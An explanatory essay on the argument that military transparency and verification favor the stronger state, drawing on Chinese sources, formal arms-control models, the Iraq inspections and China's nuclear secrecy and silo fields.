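# The argument that military transparency and verification favor the stronger power

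## What the argument claims and who has made it

Chinese officials, military officers and scholars have argued for more than twenty years that military transparency favors the stronger power. They say that when the United States asks China to disclose more about its armed forces, it is asking a weaker state to reveal its vulnerabilities to a likely opponent that risks little by showing its own strength in return. American policymakers reply that trust and cooperation are hard to build without openness. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the disagreement similarly in *China's Growing Transparency*.

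The dispute developed over budgets, ships and missiles. It now also applies to artificial intelligence, where most observers think the United States is ahead and where any agreement with China would raise the question of which side learns more from it.

### Transparency and verification

Transparency means that a state gives others information about its forces, capabilities, facilities or plans, either voluntarily or under an agreement. Simple examples are publishing a defense budget and inviting foreign officers to watch an exercise. The United Nations defines transparency in arms control as the systematic provision of information under formal and informal agreements. In a 1991 resolution, the General Assembly said it expected such exchanges to raise confidence, ease tensions and encourage restraint in making and selling arms, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives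 on Transparency and Security* (2003).

Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. If two states agree to hold no more than 1,000 missiles each, declaring how many they have is transparency, and checking whether those numbers are true is verification. States do this in two main ways. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions), which it uses to watch another state without that state's help. On-site inspection is a visit to a facility by foreign or international inspectors under agreed rules. A government can refuse entry to inspectors, but it cannot turn away a satellite in the same way.

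The Chinese statements mostly concern disclosure, and some treat verification as part of it. *Military Transparency involving China and the United States* (Lu 2012), a discussion paper for a conference in Berlin, describes verification as one means of increasing transparency. Its examples are the Treaty on Open Skies, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, the weapons inspections the UN Security Council authorized in Iraq in 1991, and the inspections North Korea accepted during the Six Party Talks on its nuclear program.

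### The statements, from 2003 to 2026

Two Chinese scholars, Zhu and Bo, made an early version of the argument in a paper for a Union of Concerned Scientists project. The Union, an American science advocacy group, ran the project with Chinese and Western arms control experts. Zhu and Bo conceded that China said relatively little about its armaments and operations. But they argued that weaker states have to rely on ambiguity, because a stronger rival that knew their weaknesses in detail would exploit them.

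*China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency* (Kardon, 2010) reports several later statements. The oldest is from the 2005 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text. It says a country may publicize its strategy and strength as conditions allow, provided that no military secrets leak. It also describes "showing a disposition of strength to the enemy" through parades, joint exercises and military visits as a form of deterrence. In October 2007, Major General Luo Yuan of the Academy of Military Sciences told *China Daily* that the degree and scope of transparency must follow the international situation of the time. The same article said that weaker states protect themselves "by being ambiguous rather than specific".

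Lu Yin, a researcher at the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), stated the argument most bluntly in October 2009: "obviously, transparency is in favor of the strong, as deterrence". She added that stronger countries use transparency to pressure or even bully weak ones. In her 2012 Berlin paper, Lu argued that a weaker country can use vagueness itself as a deterrent, and that when a stronger side insists on equal openness about unequal forces, the weaker side feels less safe and its security interests suffer.

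Teng Jianqun, a research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, made the same two points a few months earlier in *Strategic Transparency* (2012), an article for the Chinese magazine Beijing Review. He wrote that a strong country deters by making its capabilities known, and that weaker ones become "even more vulnerable if their limited military resources are exposed". He illustrated this with the empty fortress, an episode from the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* in which Zhuge Liang, a minister with no troops to defend his walls, defeats a formidable enemy by leading it to believe that the fortress is full of traps and ambushes.

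Lu, Luo and Teng also make arguments that do not depend on China being the weaker power. All three rank openness about intentions above openness about capabilities, and hold that China meets the first standard through its declared policies, such as its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Lu also maintains that trust must come before transparency. She admits that the Cold War looks like a counterexample, since the two blocs negotiated their transparency measures because they distrusted each other. She answers that negotiations preceded the treaties, so trust preceded transparency. That does not follow, because enemies negotiate too, and by her own account the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led the two blocs to negotiate.

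Luo no longer argued from weakness in *Being Open About Defense Plans and Managing Transparency* (2011), written for China-US Focus. He set out six principles that a country of any strength could adopt: national interest is supreme, political trust comes first, intentions matter more than abilities, all transparency is relative, transparency should proceed from easy matters to hard ones, and each state decides for itself how much to show.

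By contrast, if a state keeps secrets because it is weak, it should become more open as it grows stronger, since display suits the strong. Kardon thought he saw this happening in 2010. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, had just run an editorial headlined "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence", and the Ministry of National Defense had presented the parade of October 2009, with its 52 new weapons systems, as a step toward transparency. In *Understanding China's Military Transparency*, Zhou (2013) predicted that China would become more transparent as it grew more confident of its strength and of others' good intentions.

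The record since then is mixed. Pacific Forum published a comparison of defense white papers that found Chinese openness rose gradually but modestly between 1998 and 2008, to roughly the level of Southeast Asian states and well below that of Japan, South Korea and Australia. China's score fell on the Defense Transparency Index that IGCC, a University of California research institute, compiled for 2018–19, although its forces had grown a good deal in the meantime. Zhou could answer that his forecast had a second condition, the good intentions of others, and that relations with Washington had soured. Kardon's account suggests another answer, that a state can display more and more while disclosing very little, because a parade shows hardware but not whether the army can use it in combat.

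Recent official statements rely more on arguments about fairness than on arguments about exposure. In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the first Chinese white paper on the subject in twenty years. It cites China's openness about military spending, which the country has reported to the United Nations every year since 2007, as Asia News Network noted in *China releases white paper on arms control in new era*. On nuclear forces, it avoids commitments on transparency and numerical limits, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads it as showing that Beijing embraces transparency selectively and on its own terms, while extending its arms control agenda to outer space,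 cyberspace and artificial intelligence.

In September 2026 American negotiators were still urging China to be more open about its warhead numbers and to give notice of ballistic missile launches, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by the Russian outlet Mosregtoday in *США требуют от Китая реакции на данные о ядерных испытаниях*. On October 16, after President Trump spoke of consultations with China and Russia on denuclearization, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's nuclear force was not remotely on the American or Russian scale, and that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was therefore unfair, unreasonable and impossible. Sputnik reported her remarks in *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the arsenals in January 2026 at about 620 warheads for China, 5,042 for the United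 States and 5,420 for Russia, according to UA.News in *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*.

Mao's reasoning starts from inequality, as Lu's does, but it would call for a different remedy. Deep American and Russian cuts would largely answer a complaint about fairness, but they would do less for a state that worries an opponent might find its missiles.

### Mastro's study of Chinese sources

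A handful of quotations cannot show how widely Chinese strategists hold a view, particularly when many come from English-language media and conferences for foreigners. The broadest evidence is *The Vulnerability of Rising Powers*, a study by the security scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro. According to theories of war, conflict is more likely when each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, because the two may then disagree about who would win. Mastro set out to explain why China would worsen this problem by keeping its forces opaque.

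Her answer, the "vulnerability hypothesis", is that rising powers are likely to reject transparency because of the position they are in, and that this may change under certain conditions. In more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources she identified four strands of thinking that fit the hypothesis:

- The United States is inherently dangerous because it is a declining hegemon, a leading power that is losing its lead.
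- Transparency raises the risk of war during a power transition, the period in which a rising state closes in on the leader.
- Transparency gives the opponent operational advantages, that is, advantages in the conduct of military operations.
- Only the strong can use transparency to strengthen deterrence.

The second strand contradicts the usual theory. The Strategist's *PLA tries its hand at transparency* (2014) argues that a rising power that reveals weak but improving forces may tempt a stronger state to undermine it before they improve, while opacity gives it time to strengthen them.

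Mastro's sources show that this reasoning is common among Chinese strategists. It is harder to tell from them how much of China's secrecy it explains, because a government that was secretive out of habit, or to shield its army from criticism at home, would find the same arguments convenient. There is some evidence of such other motives. An April 2014 article in The Diplomat pointed out that the Chinese public also has very limited access to information about its own military. In 2010, a Chinese commentator whom Kardon cites complained that ordinary citizens had less access to the PLA than foreign officials and journalists did, a difference that fear of a stronger foreign power does not explain.

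### Why secrecy can also be dangerous

The opposing view is that secrecy causes misjudgment. A government that cannot see a rival's forces has to guess their strength, and cautious planners guess high. They buy weapons to match, the rival sees the purchases and does the same, and in a crisis either side may misread what the other can do or is about to do. IGCC linked secrecy to miscalculation when scores on its index fell by an average of 8 percent from 2015–16 to 2018–19. It called the decline worrying at a time when the potential for miscalculation was growing. But the index measures openness, so the link to miscalculation is an inference.

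Proponents of the Chinese argument do not deny any of this. Lu herself describes transparency as an important instrument for avoiding misjudgment. The two views are compatible because one mainly concerns how likely a war is and the other mainly how the weaker side would fare in it.

Greater openness can make war less likely and still leave the weaker state worse off. Suppose a weaker state faces a 4 percent chance of war over some period and would lose 100 units of whatever it values if war came. Its expected loss is 4. Openness clears up some misunderstandings and lowers the chance of war to 3 percent, but the opponent uses what it has learned to aim better, and the loss in a war rises to 150. The expected loss is now 4.5. If the loss in a war had risen only to 120, the expected loss would have been 3.6 and the state would have been better off. The outcome therefore depends on how much openness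 changes the chance of war and the damage war would do, and those changes will differ between disclosing a budget figure and disclosing the location of a missile. Scholars of arms control call the underlying problem the transparency–security trade-off, because information that proves compliance can also help an adversary in a conflict.

Secrecy also carries risks. Zhuge Liang's bluff had to work only once, but a modern state has to keep its rival guessing for decades, and a rival that suspects hidden strength can respond by arming instead of withdrawing. Showing one's forces may not help either. Where trust is low, others may take a display of new capabilities as an attempt to intimidate them, according to a report quoted in The Diplomat's *Beware Asia's Unchecked Military Power* (2015).

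### Five claims

"Transparency favors the strong" bundles together several claims that rest on different mechanisms and need different evidence:

1. Disclosure exposes weakness. A weaker side that reveals the number, location or quality of its forces tells the stronger side what to attack and what it can safely ignore.
2. Only the strong deter by showing. Proof of great strength frightens an opponent, and proof of modest strength may embolden it.
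3. The side with better intelligence profits more. Each new fact is worth more to a state that can combine it with what its satellites and intercepts already provide.
4. Agreements freeze the leader's advantage. A rule that stops both sides from adding to a capability leaves the side that built first with its lead.
5. Safety rules protect the leader's forward operations. If agreed procedures make encounters less dangerous, the state that sends ships and aircraft to the other's coast can do so at lower risk, which is why Chinese critics have compared such rules to seat belts for a speeding driver.

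Lu and Teng state the first two claims outright. The third develops Mastro's argument about operational advantages, and the fourth draws partly on Lu's remark that world powers usually made the rules on transparency and used them to contain weaker or potential opponents. The fifth comes from the dispute over American patrols near China, and it could be true even if no secret were ever revealed.

The claims are also more complicated than the slogan, because strong states keep secrets too. One of Teng's own examples is the F-117 stealth aircraft, which the United States developed in secret to have a decisive advantage in war. Strong states evidently do not gain by showing everything, and a leading state may have the most to lose from openness about the technologies that give it the lead.

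The word "favors" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the stronger side gains more than the weaker one, or that the weaker side ends up worse off than before. Lu asserts the second when she writes of harm to the weaker side's security, but much of the reasoning in the third and fifth claims supports only the first. A weaker state might sensibly accept an unequal bargain that still left it safer. It would have less reason to accept if it expected to fight the other party, because in a war the stronger side's extra gain may directly harm the weaker side.

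## How monitoring can make a state less secure

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a formal model of the transparency–security trade-off to explain why governments so often refuse monitoring. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could often save money by negotiating the same outcome. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove its rival's fear by allowing monitoring.

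### The model

Two states, A and B, bargain over a set of disputed issues in many rounds. B may arm, and A monitors B. In each round, A either makes B an offer or takes a costly action against it, such as an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up to match B's own. The model treats all these actions as one outcome, conflict, which ends the game. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms.

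An investment costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ (lambda). Success becomes public at once and improves what B can expect from a conflict. If the investment fails, A still learns of the attempt with probability τ (tau). This probability depends on A's own spies, satellites and intercepts when B is closed, and inspectors, overflights or declarations raise it when B is open.

If there is no deal, B arms and stays closed, and A either tolerates this or responds with conflict. B stays closed because openness would help A in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that this secrecy does not hide B's arming, which A already expects.

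Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A rewards it with better offers. The two sides save the costs of arming and conflict. This saving is the surplus, S, and B risks losing its share if A catches it cheating. A deal without inspections is possible if and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

G is how much better off B could expect to be once armed than if A caught and punished it. δ (delta), a number below 1, is the weight each side gives to the next round compared with this one. The right-hand side, B's temptation to cheat, is the chance that arming works times the gain, minus the cost. The left-hand side is the surplus times the chance that A finds out, either because new arms appear or because A detects a failed attempt.

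If, for example, δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05, S is 1 and G is 3, the temptation is 0.22 and the left-hand side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so τ must be at least about 0.16. A one-in-six chance of detection in each round is enough because B would probably have to cheat for many rounds before it succeeded. If the gain from arming were 6 instead of 3, A would need a detection chance of about 0.49 per round. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a state needs closer monitoring if it could arm quickly, or if a small violation would greatly change the balance of power. For example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a limit of zero.

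### How leaked information ruins a deal

Suppose A's satellites and spies give it only a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation, which is too low to support a deal. B therefore admits inspectors, and the chance rises to 50 percent. If the inspectors learn nothing else of military use, this solves the detection problem. Coe and Vaynman prove that when openness does not affect how a conflict would go, some level of inspection will always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

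Inspectors do learn other things, though. In the same example, suppose the issues in dispute are worth 10 in total to the two sides over time. A conflict would be worth 8.5 to A and 0.5 to B, with 1 lost in the fighting, and an armed B could expect 3.5. Now suppose the inspectors' reports raise A's value from conflict to 9 and lower B's to 0.2. The surplus shrinks from 1 to 0.8, because A can now get more by fighting. B's gain from arming grows from 3 to 3.3, because an unarmed and exposed B would do worse in a conflict than before. The chance of detection needed to sustain the deal rises from 16 percent to 27 percent, but the inspectors still provide 50 percent, so the deal survives.

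If the inspectors' reports raise A's value from conflict to 9.4, no deal is possible, even if the inspectors would catch every violation. A needs at least 9.4 from a deal because it could get that much by fighting. B needs at least 0.74, or it will expel the inspectors and arm openly. These minimums add up to 10.14, but only 10 is available. A deal is possible only if A's value from conflict is no more than about 9.26.

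Coe and Vaynman call these two tests the transparency requirement and the security requirement. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

### Where relative strength enters

The model has no term for which side is stronger. In the example, A's value from conflict could rise by about 0.76 before the security requirement failed. That margin depends on the cost of conflict and on the cost, odds and benefits of arming, so it would be the same if those numbers stayed fixed and the two sides had equal prospects in a conflict, at 4.5 each.

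Strength matters because it affects how quickly leaked information uses up the margin. The coordinates of a missile base are much more useful to a state with accurate long-range weapons than to one that cannot reach the base. They are also more useful if the other side has only a few bases. But a state that would win easily anyway may gain little from knowing more. The Chinese claim is therefore a special case of the model rather than a general rule. It applies when the stronger side can act on what it learns and the weaker side's defense depends on secrecy.

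A state with a closed political system also has more to lose from inspection, whether it is strong or weak. Coe and Vaynman compare a country where a free press reports on military affairs and civilian firms own the relevant sites with one where the government controls the press and the army runs the sites. The same visit would expose more secrets in the second country, including those about corruption or dissent that the government keeps from its own citizens. Part of the harm inspections would do to China may result from its choice to keep so much secret.

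In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model so that both sides can arm and both can admit monitors. A deal with inspections is possible if and only if the trade-off is mild enough for both sides, so the stronger side may be the one that refuses.

Two of the model's assumptions bear on the Chinese argument. The first is that A cannot bind itself not to use what it learns. If it could, leaks would do no harm, which gives some support to Lu's view that trust has to come before transparency. The second is that both sides already know everything about the situation except whether B is secretly arming. This leaves out the main benefit that supporters of openness claim, that it corrects mistaken beliefs about a rival's strength. The model can therefore show that inspections may be dangerous for a weaker state, but not that the danger outweighs this benefit.

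### Iraq and its inspectors

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. After the Gulf War, inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find out whether Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. American intelligence could not do this alone. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the war, and it concealed most of its biological program for years afterward, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

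By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programs, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it blocked were to sensitive sites such as presidential palaces or Special Security Office facilities. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and Saddam lived in them. The office was responsible for concealing the weapons programs and for his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

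Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. The Foreign Service Journal (2010), a magazine for American diplomats, similarly reports that the inspectors' persistence had largely disarmed Iraq, but that nobody outside the country believed it, and that American analysts came to assume the regime lied because it had weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted any inspections, however extensive, if they had posed no danger to the regime, and that the 2003 war would then not have happened. This goes further than the evidence, because a government that meant to restart its weapons programs had another reason to keep inspectors at a distance. Coe and Vaynman also cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country at modest cost, to show that thorough inspection was feasible. But the group did its work after the invasion,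 when Saddam no longer governed.

The case is stronger evidence that international inspectors do not automatically solve the problem. In principle, a neutral body could report only whether a state was complying. But this works only if the inspected state believes that its rival cannot infiltrate that body, and Iraq had good reason to doubt it.

### When a weaker state gains from ambiguity

A common alternative explanation is that Saddam was bluffing. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, cite an account in which he refused to remove all doubt about Iraq's weapons because he thought that removing it would embolden his enemies to attack. Coe and Vaynman reject the usual version of this theory, in which he wanted to deter Iran, and say that no evidence corroborates it. Saddam could have both feared a coup and been bluffing, but the two motives call for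 different remedies. Rules that kept inspectors away from his guards might have eased a fear of coups, but any effective inspection would expose a bluff.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model of the bluff, a big power with advanced weapons faces a small power that has none but can pay to try to build some. If the small power admits inspectors, they never make mistakes. The big power may be a dove, which never attacks; a hawk, which always attacks; or an opportunist, which attacks if it knows the small power is unarmed but holds back if it believes it faces an ordinary armed opponent.

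Suppose an opportunist would gain 2 by attacking an unarmed opponent, lose 8 by attacking an armed one, and lose 2 by leaving an armed one alone. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent is armed is below 25 percent, so a one-in-four suspicion is enough to protect a small power that has no weapons.

A small power can use ambiguity about whether it is armed as a cheap substitute for weapons, and in some cases this leaves both powers better off. Inspections would remove this protection and so give the small power a stronger reason to arm. Even a small power that has succeeded in arming may have reason to keep quiet. The big power thinks there is a small chance that its opponent is "crazy", meaning that it might share weapons with terrorists, and it could take a sudden disclosure as a sign of this and attack.

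In an earlier model by Sobel (1992), which Baliga and Sjöström summarize, each side's military capability was fixed. Weak countries gained from ambiguity and strong ones disliked it, as the Chinese argument would suggest. This division no longer held when Baliga and Sjöström allowed the weak country to arm. A big power may prefer ambiguity because it makes a weapons program less attractive. A small power may lose from it, because an opportunist that cannot see the small power's weapons will sometimes attack when seeing them would have deterred it. Whether ambiguity is good for the small power depends on how often such mistakes happen.

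The model fits a state that may or may not have a decisive weapon. It applies less well to China, which everyone knows is armed and which is secretive about the number, quality and location of its weapons.

### Strong states that feared inspection

Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit large warships, in the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930, but they never agreed on general limits for armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each government could see for itself. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. The naval treaties therefore had no inspections. Reliable limits on aircraft and soldiers would have required inspectors on the ground, because a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch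 to military ones, and conscription allowed a country to expand its army quickly.

The Allies had imposed such inspections on Germany after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought they had been effective. France wanted inspections in any new agreement on land or air forces, but Britain refused. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know.

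Britain's fear of inspections was partly about France, a friendly country. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack under the Locarno treaty, and French inspectors who saw the state of British stocks would have had reason to doubt that guarantee. American officials also expected to lose more than they gained from inspections, partly because Japan might learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

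Britain and the United States each had particular weaknesses that they wanted to hide, though neither was a weak power overall. The interwar record therefore supports the claim that disclosure exposes weakness, but it suggests that this problem is not limited to weaker powers.

Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three settings, Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They infer from this that the trade-off between transparency and security explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms. But the estimate doesn't measure how much of that spending a deal would have prevented if inspections had been safe.

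### Which technologies are hard to inspect

Some technologies are harder to limit than others, as the contrast between battleships and aircraft shows. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines two properties that affect this difficulty. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second, which the paper calls integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more an inspector will learn about things the agreement does not cover.

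They applied this to 24 technologies. Some changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles from 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements avoid inspections or restrict them |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Production of nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and space systems from 1970: almost no agreements |

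Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table the "dead zone", and their main example is talks on anti-satellite weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit these weapons three times between 1978 and 1989. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet side repeatedly asked for limits on the American space shuttle. The Americans refused, but they could not work out how to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk" by revealing too much. The Biological Weapons Convention is the one clear case of an agreement in the dead zone, and it has serious verification problems.

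The pattern is suggestive, but some of the groups are small, with only two cases in the most favorable one and five in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe also classified the cases themselves. They deliberately left out the balance of power to isolate the effect of technology, so their results can show that negotiations can fail for reasons other than relative strength, but not that relative strength is unimportant. They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, and suggest that governments may do better to negotiate rules on behavior than limits on possession.

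### Which monitoring tools are safe

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) sets out three factors for judging whether a new monitoring technology makes agreements easier.

The first consideration is how much a technology improves unilateral monitoring, which a state can carry out without the other's consent. Small, cheap satellites do this well. They take pictures from outside a country's borders and would be in orbit with or without an agreement, so using those pictures to check compliance creates little new danger.

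The second is "demonstrable control", the ability to limit what a tool collects and to prove to the other side that the limit holds. A host government can decide where a human inspector goes, but it cannot control where he looks or find out what he remembers. It has more control over a mounted camera, because it can fix the camera's resolution and line of sight. Drones offer little demonstrable control because they can easily leave an agreed route. AI that analyzes inspection data also offers little, because the monitored side cannot tell what the AI might infer from harmless-looking details. Demonstrable control does not help when the information needed to prove compliance is itself dangerous to reveal. To let inspectors verify that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, a state has to reveal where the base is.

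The third factor is concealment. A technology that can hide violations forces the other side to demand closer inspection, but one that can hide secrets unrelated to the agreement makes inspection safer. Many technologies do both, and Vaynman admits that it may be very hard to tell which effect is larger.

A technological gap between the two sides is most likely to hurt the weaker one when it comes to demonstrable control. If the stronger side brings equipment that the weaker side does not understand, the weaker side has to guess what it can detect. Explaining how the equipment works would give away some of the stronger side's own secrets. Vaynman notes that well-known and even outdated tools avoid this problem. For example, member states of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have wide access to the sensor technology it uses, and the treaty's organization explains its methods to those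 states and practices verification with them.

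## Hiding weakness and displaying strength: China's nuclear forces

China's nuclear arsenal is a good test of the first two claims, that disclosure exposes weakness and that only strong states can deter others by showing their forces. For decades China had few nuclear weapons and hid them carefully. It now has several hundred and is building more. If China was secretive because it was weak, it should now be becoming more open.

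### Why a small arsenal depends on secrecy

A nuclear arsenal deters an attack on itself only if some of the weapons would survive and their owner could still fire them. Specialists call the survivors a second-strike force. Its size depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker destroys 90 percent of the weapons it has located and none of the rest. If the arsenal has N weapons and the attacker has located a share f of them, N × (1 − 0.9f) survive.

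| Weapons in the arsenal | Survivors if the attacker has located half | Survivors if the attacker has located 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | about 4 |
| 600 | 330 | 114 |

Suppose a government would not attack if it expected ten warheads in return, but might take the risk at four. The arsenal of 20 deters that government only while about half of it stays hidden. The arsenal of 600 deters it with or without secrecy. Hiding locations saves more weapons in the larger arsenal, 216 compared with about seven, but the owner doesn't need them to deter an attack, so in this sense secrecy becomes less valuable as an arsenal grows.

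Missile defense makes concealment even more valuable to a small arsenal. If the attacker can shoot down five warheads, an arsenal of 20 can still land about six in retaliation when half of it is hidden, but on average none when the attacker has located 90 percent of it. An arsenal of 600 can still land 109 when 90 percent of it has been located.

An attacker would also want to know its chance of escaping retaliation altogether. If it has a 90 percent chance of locating each of the 20 weapons and a 90 percent chance of destroying each one it locates, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is about 1.5 percent. If the attacker can also shoot down five warheads, the chance that none gets through rises to about 84 percent. But if its chance of locating each weapon is only 50 percent, the chance that none gets through is below 1 percent, even with the missile defense. Real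 weapons would not be independent, because one intelligence success, such as a broken code, could reveal many of them at once.

All of this assumes that the attacker knows how many weapons there are. If it has located 18 and the total is 20, about four will survive. If the total is 40, about 24 will. An attacker that cannot rule out the larger number has to plan for it, even if the other 20 weapons don't exist. The owner would lose this protection by declaring its true total, even if it revealed no locations.

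### First-strike uncertainty

The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed this reasoning in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013). He argued that China's deterrent relied on "first strike uncertainty", the chance that a state attacking China's nuclear forces would suffer retaliation. This uncertainty arises mainly because the attacker may not know how many weapons China has or where they are. Concealment makes the weapons harder to hit and the other side's leaders less confident, so it can deter even when imperfect. Wu's example of successful concealment is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles and had no evidence afterward that it had destroyed a single launcher.

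The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, exchanged the numbers and coordinates of their strategic weapons, along with diagrams of the sites, under their arms control treaties. Wu wrote that, from the Chinese perspective, revealing the locations of China's silos would weaken deterrence and make the relationship less stable. The silos were not visible on Google Earth at the time, although he acknowledged that American reconnaissance satellites might be able to find them.

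Wu also showed how disclosing particular facts could hurt China. Its mobile missiles usually stayed in garrisons or underground in peacetime, where a surprise attack could destroy them or block the exits. Once outside, they traveled with a convoy of support trucks and could launch only from sites surveyed in advance. An attacker that knew all of those sites could stop the launches without finding any of the missiles.

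Concealment did not always protect China, however, and ambiguity evidently needs some real capability behind it to deter an adversary. Wu pointed out in an earlier version of *Certainty of Uncertainty* that the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China in 1969, five years after the first Chinese nuclear test. By his account, the Americans and Soviets came to believe that China could retaliate in the mid-1970s, when it deployed the DF-3, a mobile intermediate-range missile. China's own leaders were not confident of this until the mid-1980s.

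How much capability deterrence requires is unclear. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modeled a nuclear exchange between China and the Soviet Union in 1984, and between China and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in each case. He took this as a sign that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. The absence of an attack on China in those years does not prove that the uncertainty deterred anyone, because the two powers may have had no reason to attack.

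### How many weapons China has now

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. They work at the Federation of American Scientists and base their estimates, the most widely used public ones, on satellite images, official statements, parades and conversations with officials. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute publishes the same figure, but this is not independent confirmation because the same researchers summarize their findings for its yearbook. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that the stockpile had remained in the low 600s through 2024 and was still on track to pass 1,000 by 2030.

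China has never published a total for its nuclear warheads. To reach the Pentagon's total from the forces they can see, Kristensen and colleagues have to assign up to 160 warheads to new missile silos, and they do not know whether those silos hold any.

Foreign estimates of China's arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. In 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. The Federation of American Scientists once halved its own estimate, to about 200 warheads. More recent estimates have been too low. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, stated in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous American estimate.

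The table above overstates how much safer an arsenal of 620 warheads is than one of 20. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China's intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can reach the continental United States, could deliver a little over 400 warheads. If an attacker located 90 percent of those and destroyed 90 percent of the ones it located, about 76 would be left. They also think that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, mostly in regional depots and in one hardened facility in the Qinling mountains. An attacker that struck the depots before China moved the warheads out would have far fewer than 620 targets. Even so, Kristensen and colleagues judge that no adversary could prevent China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because China has launchers in tunnels across vast mountainous areas and would probably have time to arm them as a crisis developed.

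### The silo fields

In March 2020 China began building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. Foreign researchers found them on commercial satellite images, which they released in 2021 (Wieninger 2025, *China's Nuclear Rise*). The field at Yumen in Gansu has 120 silos, the one at Hami in Xinjiang has 110, and the one at Yulin in Inner Mongolia has 90. At Yumen and Hami the silos stand about three kilometers apart in a nearly perfect triangular grid. China's armed forces build to standard layouts like this, so a researcher who has studied one base can recognize others more easily.

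The Chinese government did not comment at first, and state media dismissed the silos as windmills. Officials later denied that China was significantly expanding its nuclear forces, but said it was modernizing them for "reliability and safety reasons". *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) adds that many Chinese nuclear experts seem to have been as surprised as anyone. Shortly before the discovery, senior experts, including military ones, had argued that China's deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvement. The secrecy therefore left China's own specialists at least as uninformed as foreign ones.

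China could not hide the silos, but it has hidden what is in them. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of them with missiles. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in images from several commercial companies, but it may have happened when no commercial satellite was imaging the sites. It is also unclear whether missiles in the silos would carry warheads in peacetime, or how many silos China plans to fill. There is similar uncertainty about the DF-26, a mobile missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen and colleagues assign, with considerable uncertainty, about 100 nuclear warheads to a force of some 300 launchers.

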